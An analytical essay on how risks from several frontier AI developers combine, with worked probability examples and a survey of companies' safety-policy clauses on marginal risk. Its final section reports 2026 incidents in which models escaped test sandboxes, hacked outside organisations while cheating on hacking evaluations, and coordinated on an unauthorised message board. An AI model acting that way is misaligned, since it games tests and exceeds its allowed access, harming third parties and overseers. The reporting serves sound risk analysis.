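# Total risk and individual responsibility when several AI developers reach the same dangerous capability

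## The claim that one developer adds little to a shared risk

Several companies now train AI models that can do dangerous work, such as finding and exploiting flaws in well-protected computer systems. Each company decides for itself what to build, whom to offer it to and how to protect it, but the public faces the danger from all the models at once. This situation has led some of the largest AI companies to argue in their safety policies that their own models add little to a danger that competitors' models have already created.

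Suppose five companies each sell a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Someone asks each company to withdraw its model until its protections improve. Each replies that the people it turned away would go to one of the other four, so its withdrawal would change little. All five models stay on sale. Each reply may be correct, yet the chance that a novice succeeds is far higher than if all five had withdrawn.

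Companies like these are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Many of them publish a safety policy. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, describes such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as protocols for keeping the risks from the most advanced models at an acceptable level. These policies centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger protections. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology when it can give someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a similar threshold for models that significantly help people with, for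 example, an undergraduate science degree. Developers do reach these thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels.

Once a model passes a threshold, its developer needs safeguards, measures that make a capable model less likely to cause harm. Some guard against malicious users, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering those requests out, monitoring for repeated attempts, and limiting access to vetted customers. Others guard against the model doing harm unprompted, for instance by limiting what it can reach. Securing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, keeps thieves from copying the model and removing its other safeguards.

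The argument about shared risk is mostly an argument about safeguards. A company can admit that its model is dangerous and still argue that strict safeguards on it add little safety while someone else offers the same capability with weaker ones.

### Absolute, marginal and total risk

Whether one developer adds little to a shared risk depends on which kind of risk one means. Absolute risk is the probability and severity of harm from one developer's models, with nothing subtracted for what others do. Total risk, which some writers call aggregate or ecosystem risk, is the risk from all developers' models taken together. Marginal risk is the risk with a model minus the risk in a stated baseline, which is the state of the world used for comparison.

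*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes four possible baselines: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The five companies in the example all use a version of the competitor baseline. Each compares total risk in the world as it is with total risk if its own model did not exist and everyone else went on as before. The difference is the company's marginal contribution.

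Some invented numbers show how much these quantities can differ. Suppose that in a given year one group sets out to make a biological weapon. Without AI, its chance of success is 1 in 1,000. With unrestricted help from any one of the five models, its chance is 10 in 1,000, and help from a second model adds nothing. The table gives the marginal risk of one company's model, A, in three scenarios.

| The world without model A | Risk without A | Risk with A | Marginal risk of A |
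|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model can help the group | 1 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 |
| Four other models give the same help | 10 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Four other models exist, but their safeguards hold the group's chance to 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 | 8 in 1,000 |

Model A is the same in every row, and so is its absolute risk: a group that has its help succeeds 10 times in 1,000. Only the surroundings differ. Where four other models give the same help, A is high in absolute risk and adds nothing at the margin. But the same calculation gives zero for each of the other four companies too. Add the five marginal contributions together and the sum is zero, although the five models have between them made the attack ten times as likely. Marginal contributions are not shares of the total, and nobody can recover the total by adding them up. (Real risks combine less neatly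 than this, and it takes some arithmetic to say how.)

Williams and colleagues still think marginal risk is a sensible measure in general. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so a comparison is often possible where an absolute probability would be guesswork. They object specifically to the competitor baseline, which they consider unusual. European transport regulation, for instance, includes the principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

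The AI companies themselves use more than one baseline, sometimes within a single document. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. The company kept that date in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements. But when a group of OpenAI leaders judges whether safeguards suffice, the Preparedness Framework directs them to consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. Similarly, the misuse thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refer to a world without generative AI, but the framework's test for accepting the remaining risk includes what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them.

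A company uses a fixed baseline to judge whether its model is dangerous and a moving one to help decide how much protection the model gets. It can therefore declare without contradiction that its model has crossed a threshold and that releasing it adds little risk. A drawback of the moving baseline is that as more companies cross the threshold with weak safeguards, the measured risk added by each new release falls because the world has become more dangerous.

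### What the companies have written

The argument is most direct when a developer's policy uses it to permit lowering the developer's own safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governmental authorities. A broader clause, added in October 2024, remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025. Under that clause, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason, in the wording that Williams and colleagues reprint, was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act on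 it.

OpenAI added a section headed "Marginal risk" to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025; the first version had no equivalent. The section lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival has a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August, so the section may not last in its present form.

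Google DeepMind's version of the claim is based on the value of protection instead of the size of the harm. Version 3.1 of its framework, published on April 17, 2026, keeps a passage from version 3.0 of September 2025. The passage says that certain protections lose much of their social value unless the industry adopts them broadly, and that DeepMind's own adoption would reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A February 2025 version also warned that DeepMind's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but the company dropped that line in September 2025. Version 3.1 is much closer to Anthropic's old clause in another sentence, which says that Google DeepMind considers the marginal risk of its own release "likely low" where rival models are as capable as its own and have little protection.

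Anthropic has since moved towards the same position, and it completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic states that the overall level of catastrophic risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". The company now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone, partly because it thinks pausing alone could make the world less safe. It describes its previous policy as a commitment to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. This description oversimplifies the 2025 policy, which contained the exception just quoted.

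The new policy is more open about the distinction between the two kinds of risk. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited, and it accepts extra reporting duties when it relies on a marginal argument. It defines a marginal argument as one that its own risks are relatively lower in view of the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. Perhaps Anthropic cannot avoid the risks that other developers create, but those developers can, and each of them could equally call Anthropic's risks unavoidable.

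Meta built the comparison into its threshold. Under the framework it first issued in February 2025, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model met the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If this test were applied literally to the five companies, none of their models would meet the threshold, because the attack could go ahead without any one of them by using another. Meta may not have applied the test this literally; Williams and colleagues found it unclear how the company put it into practice.

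Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier document on April 7, 2026, changed the main standard to "substantially contribute to". A model contributes substantially if it is "a material factor in a given outcome". All five models could be material factors at once, so more models can meet this standard than the old one. The old phrase survives in only one part of the critical tier. Meta also softened the consequences of crossing a threshold. The earlier measures were "Stop" and "Do not release", but the company may now go ahead if it has validated sufficient safeguards.

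As of October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, and Williams and colleagues counted at least six that refer, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These references differ a good deal in strength. Microsoft considers what a model adds beyond currently available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon considers whether a model provides help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include competitors' models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave any detailed reason for comparing themselves with others. The count predates the 2026 revisions by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so it is better evidence that the idea had spread than of what each company's policy now contains.

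### Three claims that people run together

These clauses and the five companies' replies rest on three separate claims: that a developer adds little to the risk, that its restraint would change nothing, and that it is therefore not responsible. In conversation, people tend to treat these as one claim, but each can be true while another is false, and evidence for one may not support the others.

To support the claim that its addition to a shared risk is small, a company has to know that a competitor's model has the dangerous ability, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that people bent on harm would get the same help there. This is hard to establish from outside, and developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that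 required them, as Williams and colleagues recount. Whether the addition is small also depends on how large the harm would be. OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for events on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people by 1 in 1,000, the increase looks negligible as a probability but amounts to five expected deaths a year.

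"My restraint would change nothing" is a prediction about what others will do. A developer's marginal contribution cannot settle it, because that figure assumes that everyone else carries on as before, and competitors may not. Suppose A's competitors have good safeguards, so that A's unguarded model adds 8 in 1,000 to the risk, but a sixth company is ready to release an equally unguarded model the week A withdraws. A's restraint would then achieve almost nothing, even though its marginal contribution is large. Conversely, A might add nothing today, yet its restraint would matter a great deal if its withdrawal gave a government the confidence to demand the same of the other four.

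The companies' own clauses are a reason to doubt that others would carry on as before. If OpenAI may adjust its safeguards to another developer's, and Google DeepMind weighs the protections on other public models, then a company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the baseline its competitors use to judge theirs. GovAI raised a related worry about Anthropic's 2026 rewrite in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If that fear is well founded, one developer's conduct influences the rest, for good or ill. Google DeepMind's point about broad adoption also leaves some value in a single company's protection, since a measure's value is "significantly reduced", rather than eliminated, when others fail to adopt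 it.

The conclusion "I am therefore not responsible" is moral or legal, so it needs a premise beyond any measurement of risk, roughly that people are responsible only for harm that would not have happened without them. Suppose the five companies are right about the facts, and an attack carried out with the help of model A would have happened with another model's help had A been unavailable. The harm is then overdetermined, which means that it would have happened even if any one of its contributors had held back. On this premise, A's developer is not responsible, and B's developer would not have been responsible had the attackers chosen B. Five companies could therefore supply the means for an attack, and none of them would be responsible for it. One may accept that result or take it as a sign that the premise is wrong. The clauses quoted here do not argue for the premise, and Anthropic and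 OpenAI seem not to rely on it fully, since both accepted duties of disclosure for the case where they expected to add little to the risk.

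## How separate risks combine into a total

In the earlier example, five companies could each truthfully report that their model added no risk, because a second model was no help to someone who already had help from the first. With another kind of hazard, the same five companies would each add nearly all of their absolute risk, and the existence of the other four models would not excuse any of them. How much each company adds depends on how the separate risks combine, and basic probability theory is enough to calculate it. The percentages in the worked examples are illustrations, not estimates of any real company's risk.

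### Independent failures

Take a hazard that needs no attacker. Suppose that in any given year each developer has a probability p of losing control of one of its models, with catastrophic results. Suppose also that these failures are independent, which means that a failure at one company makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. One developer gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. Two developers both get through with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N developers with probability (1 − p)^N. The total risk, here the chance that at least one of them fails, is whatever remains:

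total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

To find what the last developer adds, subtract the total for N − 1 developers from the total for N. The difference simplifies to

marginal contribution = p(1 − p)^(N−1)

Here p is the chance that the last developer fails, and (1 − p)^(N−1) is the chance that none of the others does. The last developer changes the outcome only in a year when it alone fails.

If each of five developers carries an independent 1% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.90%. With four developers it is 3.94%, so the fifth adds 0.96 percentage points, only 0.04 less than if it were the sole developer. Williams and colleagues describe this kind of hazard when they write that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, two such models could double it. For two models, the formula gives 1.99%.

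If p rises to 50%, the total risk is 96.9% with five developers and 93.8% with four, so the fifth adds 3.1 percentage points. That is only about three times what it added before, even though each developer is fifty times as dangerous.

The discount comes from overdetermination. In a year when two developers fail, the catastrophe would have happened even if either one of them had not failed, so subtraction attributes it to neither. The five developers' marginal contributions sum to 5p(1 − p)^4, the probability that exactly one of them fails. The rest of the total risk is the probability that two or more fail. At 1% each, the contributions sum to 4.80 of the 4.90 percentage points of total risk. At 50% each, they sum to only 15.6 of 96.9 points, and the other 81.3 points are not part of any developer's marginal contribution.

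If the risks are independent, a developer's marginal contribution equals its absolute risk multiplied by the chance that no other developer causes a catastrophe. A company that claims to add only a tenth of its absolute risk must therefore believe that its competitors have a 90% chance of causing the catastrophe without it, which makes the claim a poor reassurance. If each developer's risk were 1% a year, it would take 69 competitors to halve a company's marginal contribution.

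A developer's contribution to total risk also depends on the period considered. Over ten years, five developers at 1% a year have a 39.5% chance of at least one failure, and four have a 33.1% chance. The fifth therefore adds 6.4 percentage points, which is 67% of its absolute ten-year risk of 9.6%. Over one year, its contribution is 96% of its absolute risk, even though it works just as carefully.

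Research on accidents in pathogen laboratories uses the same formula, with the number of laboratories multiplied by the number of years as the exponent. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, used a yearly chance of 0.2% per laboratory that an infection acquired there escapes into the community. Over ten years, the chance of an escape is 1.98% for one laboratory and 45% for thirty. Simple addition would give 60% for thirty, so the overlap between risks matters at this scale. The virologist Ron Fouchier had estimated a far lower risk for his own laboratory, one in a million a year. At that rate, thirty laboratories have only a 0.03% chance of an escape in ten years, and Klotz remarks that any escape would probably be the only one, since two are much less probable. When risks are that small, overdetermination barely changes the total.

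All of this assumes that the only question is whether a catastrophe happens at all. That assumption suits human extinction, which can happen only once, but a second pandemic or a second attack on a power grid does further harm. When we count the expected number of disasters, the discount for risk from other developers disappears. If five developers each have a 50% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the expected number is 2.5. With four developers it is 2, so the fifth adds 0.5. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause harm on the scale of a civilisation, warns that the probability of a particular catastrophe is not interchangeable with expected loss. A company that quotes a small marginal contribution should state whether it means probability or expected loss.

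### Interchangeable models

Misuse risks may not add together across companies, because an attacker whom one company turns away may go to another. If any one unguarded model creates a 2% yearly risk of a successful attack and further models add nothing, five such models also create a 2% risk. The total stays at 2% until all five are gone, so each company's marginal contribution is zero.

When failures are independent, overdetermination requires two companies to fail in the same year, so it hardly matters when p is small. Under full substitution, any of four other companies could have supplied each attack, so the discount is 100% however small the risk is.

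The calculation changes a little when safeguards differ in quality. If every attacker finds the least protected model, the total equals the largest of the separate risks. Suppose four careful companies each hold the risk from their models to 0.2%, while a fifth, careless company allows 2%. The total is 2%, and it would stay at 2% even if the other four let their safeguards slip until each model's risk was just below that level. This way of combining risks best fits the clauses that allow a company to relax its safeguards after a competitor has, and it also fits OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer.

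The four companies added no immediate risk by relaxing their safeguards, but they made the total risk harder to reduce later, an effect the marginal figure doesn't include. Before they relaxed, the careless company could have cut the total from 2% to 0.2% by repairing its own safeguards. Afterwards the same repair achieves almost nothing, because the other four models are nearly as easy to misuse.

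A contribution of exactly zero also requires every attacker to switch, and to do as well with the new model as with the old. Suppose instead that the attackers are spread evenly over the five models, so that 0.4 points of the 2% run through each, and that a quarter of those whom a company turns away give up. One withdrawal then removes 0.1 points. That is small, but it is a real reduction, and a company that reported zero would be wrong. (How often attackers really switch is a matter for evidence.)

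Marginal contributions can also sum to more than the total. Suppose an attack has five stages, and each of five models can help only with a different stage. Together the models create a 2% risk, but any four of them create none. Each model's marginal contribution is therefore 2 percentage points, and the contributions sum to 10 points, five times the actual risk.

Epidemiologists routinely meet this problem when they measure a risk factor by its population attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear if the factor did. This fraction is the factor's marginal contribution. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, cite published fractions for deaths from oesophageal cancer: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 18.6% for high body mass index, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%, even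 without counting other causes.

Their analysis of oral cancer in Taiwanese men attributes 19.7% of deaths to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, and 27.1% to the two acting together. Ending smoking would prevent the first and third groups of deaths, or 46.8%, and ending betel chewing would prevent the second and third, or 45.6%. The last two percentages add up to 92.4%, but ending both habits would prevent only 65.3% of deaths, because the sum counts the deaths that need both causes twice.

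Marginal contributions add up to less than the total risk when either of two causes would have been enough by itself, and to more than the total when the harm needed both. They add up to exactly the total only when the causes neither overlap nor depend on one another, and to approximately the total when the risks are small and independent.

### Shared causes of failure

Independence is a strong assumption for companies that train similar systems by similar methods. A flaw in a technique they all use could defeat several companies' safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that a shared cause can cancel the benefit of backups. Their lecture slides credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures, starting with a guideline in the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

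Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance of a shared cause that makes all five developers fail, and that each developer also has a separate 0.5% chance of failing for reasons of its own. Each developer's absolute risk is still very nearly 1%. The probability that none of these six causes occurs in a given year is 0.995^6, so the total risk is 2.96%, compared with 4.90% when the failures were independent. With four developers the total is 2.48%. The fifth therefore adds 0.49 points, about half of its absolute risk, because the total for four already includes the shared cause.

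A common weakness makes the public safer by this measure because it bunches the failures together. Over 10,000 such years, five independent developers would fail about 500 times, spread over some 490 different years. With the shared cause they would still fail about 500 times, but in only 296 different years. The bad years would be much worse, though, because all five would fail together in about 50 of them. The chance that all five fail in the same year rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 200.

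With two developers, the chance that at least one fails equals the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both fail. If each developer's chance stays at 1%, any increase in the chance that both fail lowers the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (2025) applies this to two-component systems whose components are wrongly assumed to be independent. If that assumption makes a system that needs both components look less reliable than it is, it makes a system that needs only one look more reliable than it is, and vice versa.

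The public is safe only if every developer's safeguards hold, so when developers share weaknesses, assuming their failures are independent overstates the chance that at least one will fail. Within one company, however, safeguards are supposed to back each other up, and harm gets through only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the techniques are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 1 in 10, the same as with a single technique. A weakness shared across both safeguards and companies could leave each company's absolute risk much higher than it believed, and the overlap between companies' failures would do little to offset that increase.

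Engineers often describe the shared part of a component's failure rate with a single number, the beta factor, which can also describe how much of their risk AI developers share. In the example above it is about 50%. If it were 10%, five developers with 1% absolute risk each would have a total risk of 4.5%, and the fifth would add 0.87 percentage points, close to the figures for full independence.

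There are reasons to expect a good deal of overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

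*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. Its suggested explanations are overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and a common basic architecture, though some of the models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

Neither figure can be used as a beta factor, because wrong answers to exam questions are very different from failed safeguards. Dung and Mai's work is more relevant. They compared seven alignment techniques, methods for making AI systems behave as intended, against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share failure conditions. Their analysis is theoretical and isn't based on records of actual failures. Together, these results are a reason not to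 assume a low beta factor, but they don't support any particular number.

### Dividing the total by the number of developers

Dividing the total risk by the number of developers gives a rough estimate of one developer's marginal risk. David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher, used this shortcut in an essay on the online forum LessWrong that attacked the use of marginal risk to justify dangerous development. Only three to ten frontier developers exist, depending on how one counts, so naively one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Krueger doubted that a reduction of this size could make an unacceptable chance of human extinction acceptable.

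A commenter replied with a counterexample. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence able to kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of making it sufficiently safe by then. The three are equally likely to build one first, and the first one settles the outcome, because a safe superintelligence would stop dangerous ones from arising later. The chance that at least one developer builds a superintelligence is 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%, and 90% of those cases are fatal, so the total risk is 89.28%. With two developers, the same calculation gives 96% × 90%, or 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, while dividing the total by three would have assigned it nearly 30.

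Krueger accepted the correction and added a footnote to the essay with two reasons why simple division overstates marginal risk. The first is overdetermination, meaning that if either of two rogue AIs would have killed everyone, the second makes no difference. The second is that developers use similar technology, so their risks are correlated. Krueger also replied that the naive calculation is more accurate when the risk is smaller, and that extra developers may intensify competition and so encourage more risk-taking. Calculations that assume other developers' behavior stays fixed omit this last effect.

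The worked examples support Krueger's remark about size. For five independent developers at 1% each, dividing the total by five gives 0.98 points, almost exactly the true marginal contribution of 0.96. At 50% each, division gives 19.4 points, but the true contribution is only 3.1. With full substitution, division gives 0.4 points when the true contribution is zero. The commenter's scenario, which the commenter also called terrible, is at the high-risk end of this range, where the third developer adds little because the first two have already made disaster very likely.

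Krueger's point about correlation applies even if no single event strikes all the developers at once, because their risks can also be correlated through shared uncertainty about whether a safety method works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the method all five developers rely on is unsound. If it is unsound, each developer has an independent 10% chance of catastrophe in a year, and if it is sound, none has any. Without knowing which is true, we would put each developer's risk at 1%. The total is 4.1%, rather than the 4.9% it would be if the risks were independent, and the fifth developer adds 0.66 percentage points.

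In the commenter's model, adding a developer can also lower the total risk. If the third developer has a 50% chance of making its superintelligence safe and the other two have a 10% chance each, the total risk with all three is 76.1%. This is about 10 points lower than with the first two alone, because the more careful third developer sometimes reaches superintelligence first. Another participant thought that people at AI companies justify their work in roughly this way, hoping to improve the odds. The benefit depends on two strong assumptions, that the winner can prevent all later dangers and that a third competitor doesn't make the other two hurry.

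Another argument in Krueger's essay still holds after the correction. A developer can make any marginal increase look small by taking smaller steps, but many developers taking small steps can still raise the total quickly. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds less than 0.1 points to the yearly risk. Five companies each release four models that year, and each model adds 0.09 points. All twenty releases pass, and the yearly risk rises by about 1.8 points. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question how to describe risk in a way that is comparable between companies and also captures the risk that accumulates across all of them.

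### Counting a developer first or last

Much of the disagreement over how much risk a developer contributes comes from the order in which developers are counted. When the five independent developers with a 50% risk are counted one at a time, the first adds 50 percentage points to the total, and the others add 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125. These figures sum to the total of 96.9% in any order, because each developer's contribution is measured from the total reached before it. With interchangeable models, the first developer adds all 2 points and the rest add nothing. In the LessWrong example, the three developers add 72, 14.4 and 2.88 points.

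The marginal contribution in the companies' policies treats the company doing the calculation as the last to release its model. Any one company may reasonably ask what would happen if it alone withdrew, but five companies cannot all be last, so their five answers assume different orders. Using release dates would settle the order, but it would assign all the risk to the first company. A company could then reduce its contribution to zero, without changing its model, by waiting a month for a competitor to release first.

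The same ambiguity arises in medicine. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, describe a study in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. Dust adds only 10.0 points if smoking is counted first, but if dust is counted first, it is also credited with any cases the two causes share. Mason and Tu describe an earlier proposal to average each factor's contribution over every possible order, which makes the shares sum to the total. With five interchangeable models, each would come first in one-fifth of the orders and so receive 0.4 of the 2 points. The averaging does not establish whether this would be a fair way to divide responsibility or a limit on risk.

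The table gives the worked examples. The risk with one developer is also the risk that any developer adds if it is counted first. The last column is the sum of the risks that the five developers would report adding if each counted itself last.

| How the risks combine | Risk with one developer | Total with five | Added by the fifth | Sum of five marginal contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, 1% each | 1.00% | 4.90% | 0.96 points | 4.80 points |
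| Independent failures, 50% each | 50.0% | 96.9% | 3.1 points | 15.6 points |
| Full substitution, any one model creates a 2% risk | 2.00% | 2.00% | 0 | 0 |
| Shared cause at 0.5%, plus a separate cause at 0.5% each | 1.00% | 2.96% | 0.49 points | 2.44 points |
| All five models necessary for a 2% risk | 0 | 2.00% | 2.00 points | 10.00 points |

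## What one more capable developer adds in practice

Which of these patterns a real hazard follows depends on how the harm happens, which differs between misuse, accidents and loss of control. Arithmetic alone cannot determine it.

### Deliberate misuse

Substitution matters most for misuse, since a malicious user can choose among suppliers. Williams and colleagues consider a company that lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable competitor. They set out three conditions that must all hold for total misuse risk to stay the same.

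Attackers must know about the competitor's weakly protected model. Williams and colleagues rate this condition "questionable". The public may not know what a model can do, so an attacker may settle for a famous model even if a lesser-known one would help more. That attacker gains if the famous model then loses its safeguards. This ignorance is probably most common among novices, the people the companies' biological thresholds describe. A well-funded team of experts would find the least protected model sooner.

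Attackers must also be able to switch models easily. This too is "questionable", although Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases. The main exception is moving from a closed model, which runs on its developer's computers, to an open-weight model, which users download and run themselves. That can take hardware and skill. Open-weight models are likely to have the weakest protection, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. The least protected model may therefore be hard to use.

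Finally, attackers must gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely. They cite research which found that models with different strengths can together enable more harm than any one of them alone.

To see how much a failed condition matters, it helps to break the harm into parts. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this for each type of attack:

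expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose ten groups attempt an attack each year. Each has a 0.1% chance of success unaided and a 1% chance with help from one unguarded model. Six of the groups know of such a model and four do not, so we should expect 0.064 successful attacks a year. If a second, better-known company then drops its safeguards, the other four groups get help too, and the expected number rises to 0.10. If using both models raises a group's chance to 1.5%, the six groups that already had help also benefit, and the expected number reaches 0.13, about twice the original.

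If nine of the ten groups had known of the first model and gained nothing from a second, the company's decision would have raised the expected number of attacks by only about a tenth. The GovAI verdicts are judgements, not measurements of how attackers behave, and a failed condition shows only that the added risk is above zero. The companies' argument is still most plausible for misuse, but a company that relies on it needs to estimate what attackers know and how they choose between models.

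How a newcomer releases its model also affects the risk. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. Restricted access lowers the factor below 1. Open weights can raise it above 1, because people can copy the model, retrain it and build it into autonomous tools. These values are illustrative assumptions, but a newcomer with no new capability can still add risk by offering an existing one in a form that is harder to control.

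### Accidents among ordinary users

Accidents, in which a model harms people by behaving in ways nobody intended, do more harm as more people are exposed. They involve no attacker who can switch to the model with the weakest safeguards. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad medical advice, help with a suicide attempt, and the delusions that some people call "AI psychosis". Someone who follows dangerous advice from company A's model is no safer because company B's model gives the same advice to its own users. If A lowers its safeguards to B's level, A's users face a new danger, and the total risk rises however weak B's safeguards already were.

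A new company is a slightly different case, because some of its users would otherwise have used a rival's product. Its effect on yearly harm is

new users × entrant's harm rate + diverted users × (entrant's harm rate − rival's harm rate)

In an industry where one user in a million suffers serious harm each year, an entrant that attracts 20 million users and has the same rate of harm adds 20 cases a year if those users had never used AI before. It adds none if they all came from rivals. If its product is twice as dangerous, it adds 40 cases in the first situation and 20 in the second. An entrant whose product is no safer than its rivals' therefore adds no harm only if every user came from a rival whose product was exactly as safe.

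Williams and colleagues expect that exposure would rise but give no figures. The size of the increase probably differs between a young market, where a free product brings in people who had never used AI, and a saturated one. Many people also use more than one service, so hours of use would be a better measure of exposure than the number of accounts.

### Loss of control

A developer can lose control of a model before any customer uses it, during training or internal tests, and a competitor's equally dangerous model does nothing to prevent this. Each developer's training run therefore adds another chance of failure, roughly as in the independent case in the earlier arithmetic. Williams and colleagues suggest that the total risk could be even higher than that arithmetic gives, because several escaped systems might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code. This is speculative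 but hard to rule out.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of two competing firms, assumes that the danger depends only on how far the leader has advanced, as if disaster struck when the technology crossed some unknown threshold. A follower with nearly the same technology adds no direct risk. On this assumption, a fifth developer that stays behind the leader affects the risk only if it changes what the leader does.

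The disagreement is about where the danger comes from. If any system above a certain level of ability is uncontrollable, however it is trained, then Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is right, and companies that reach that level after the first add no further risk. If the danger comes from flaws in particular training runs, each additional run adds risk. Both probably contribute. But a flaw in a technique that every company uses is likely to appear in all their models, so the risks from separate runs are not independent.

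### Models that broke out of tests in 2026

Cybersecurity tests provide some evidence on whether failures recur across companies. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack over several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

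Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It later found a fourth incident. In August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Google has since confirmed that its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, according to a report that Willison (2026) quotes.

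The incidents at four companies in one year had about three independent causes. They are therefore weaker evidence that each new developer brings a new chance of failure than the number of companies or victims suggests. The same testing firm, Irregular, ran the environments in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, and in a second OpenAI incident, which ComplexDiscovery distinguishes from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the later disclosures to the issue that one customer made public on July 30, which arose from a single test scenario. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains that the agent in the Hugging Face attack reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas configuration errors had left the connection open in the Meta and Anthropic cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and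 security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access and the model used it to take unauthorised actions.

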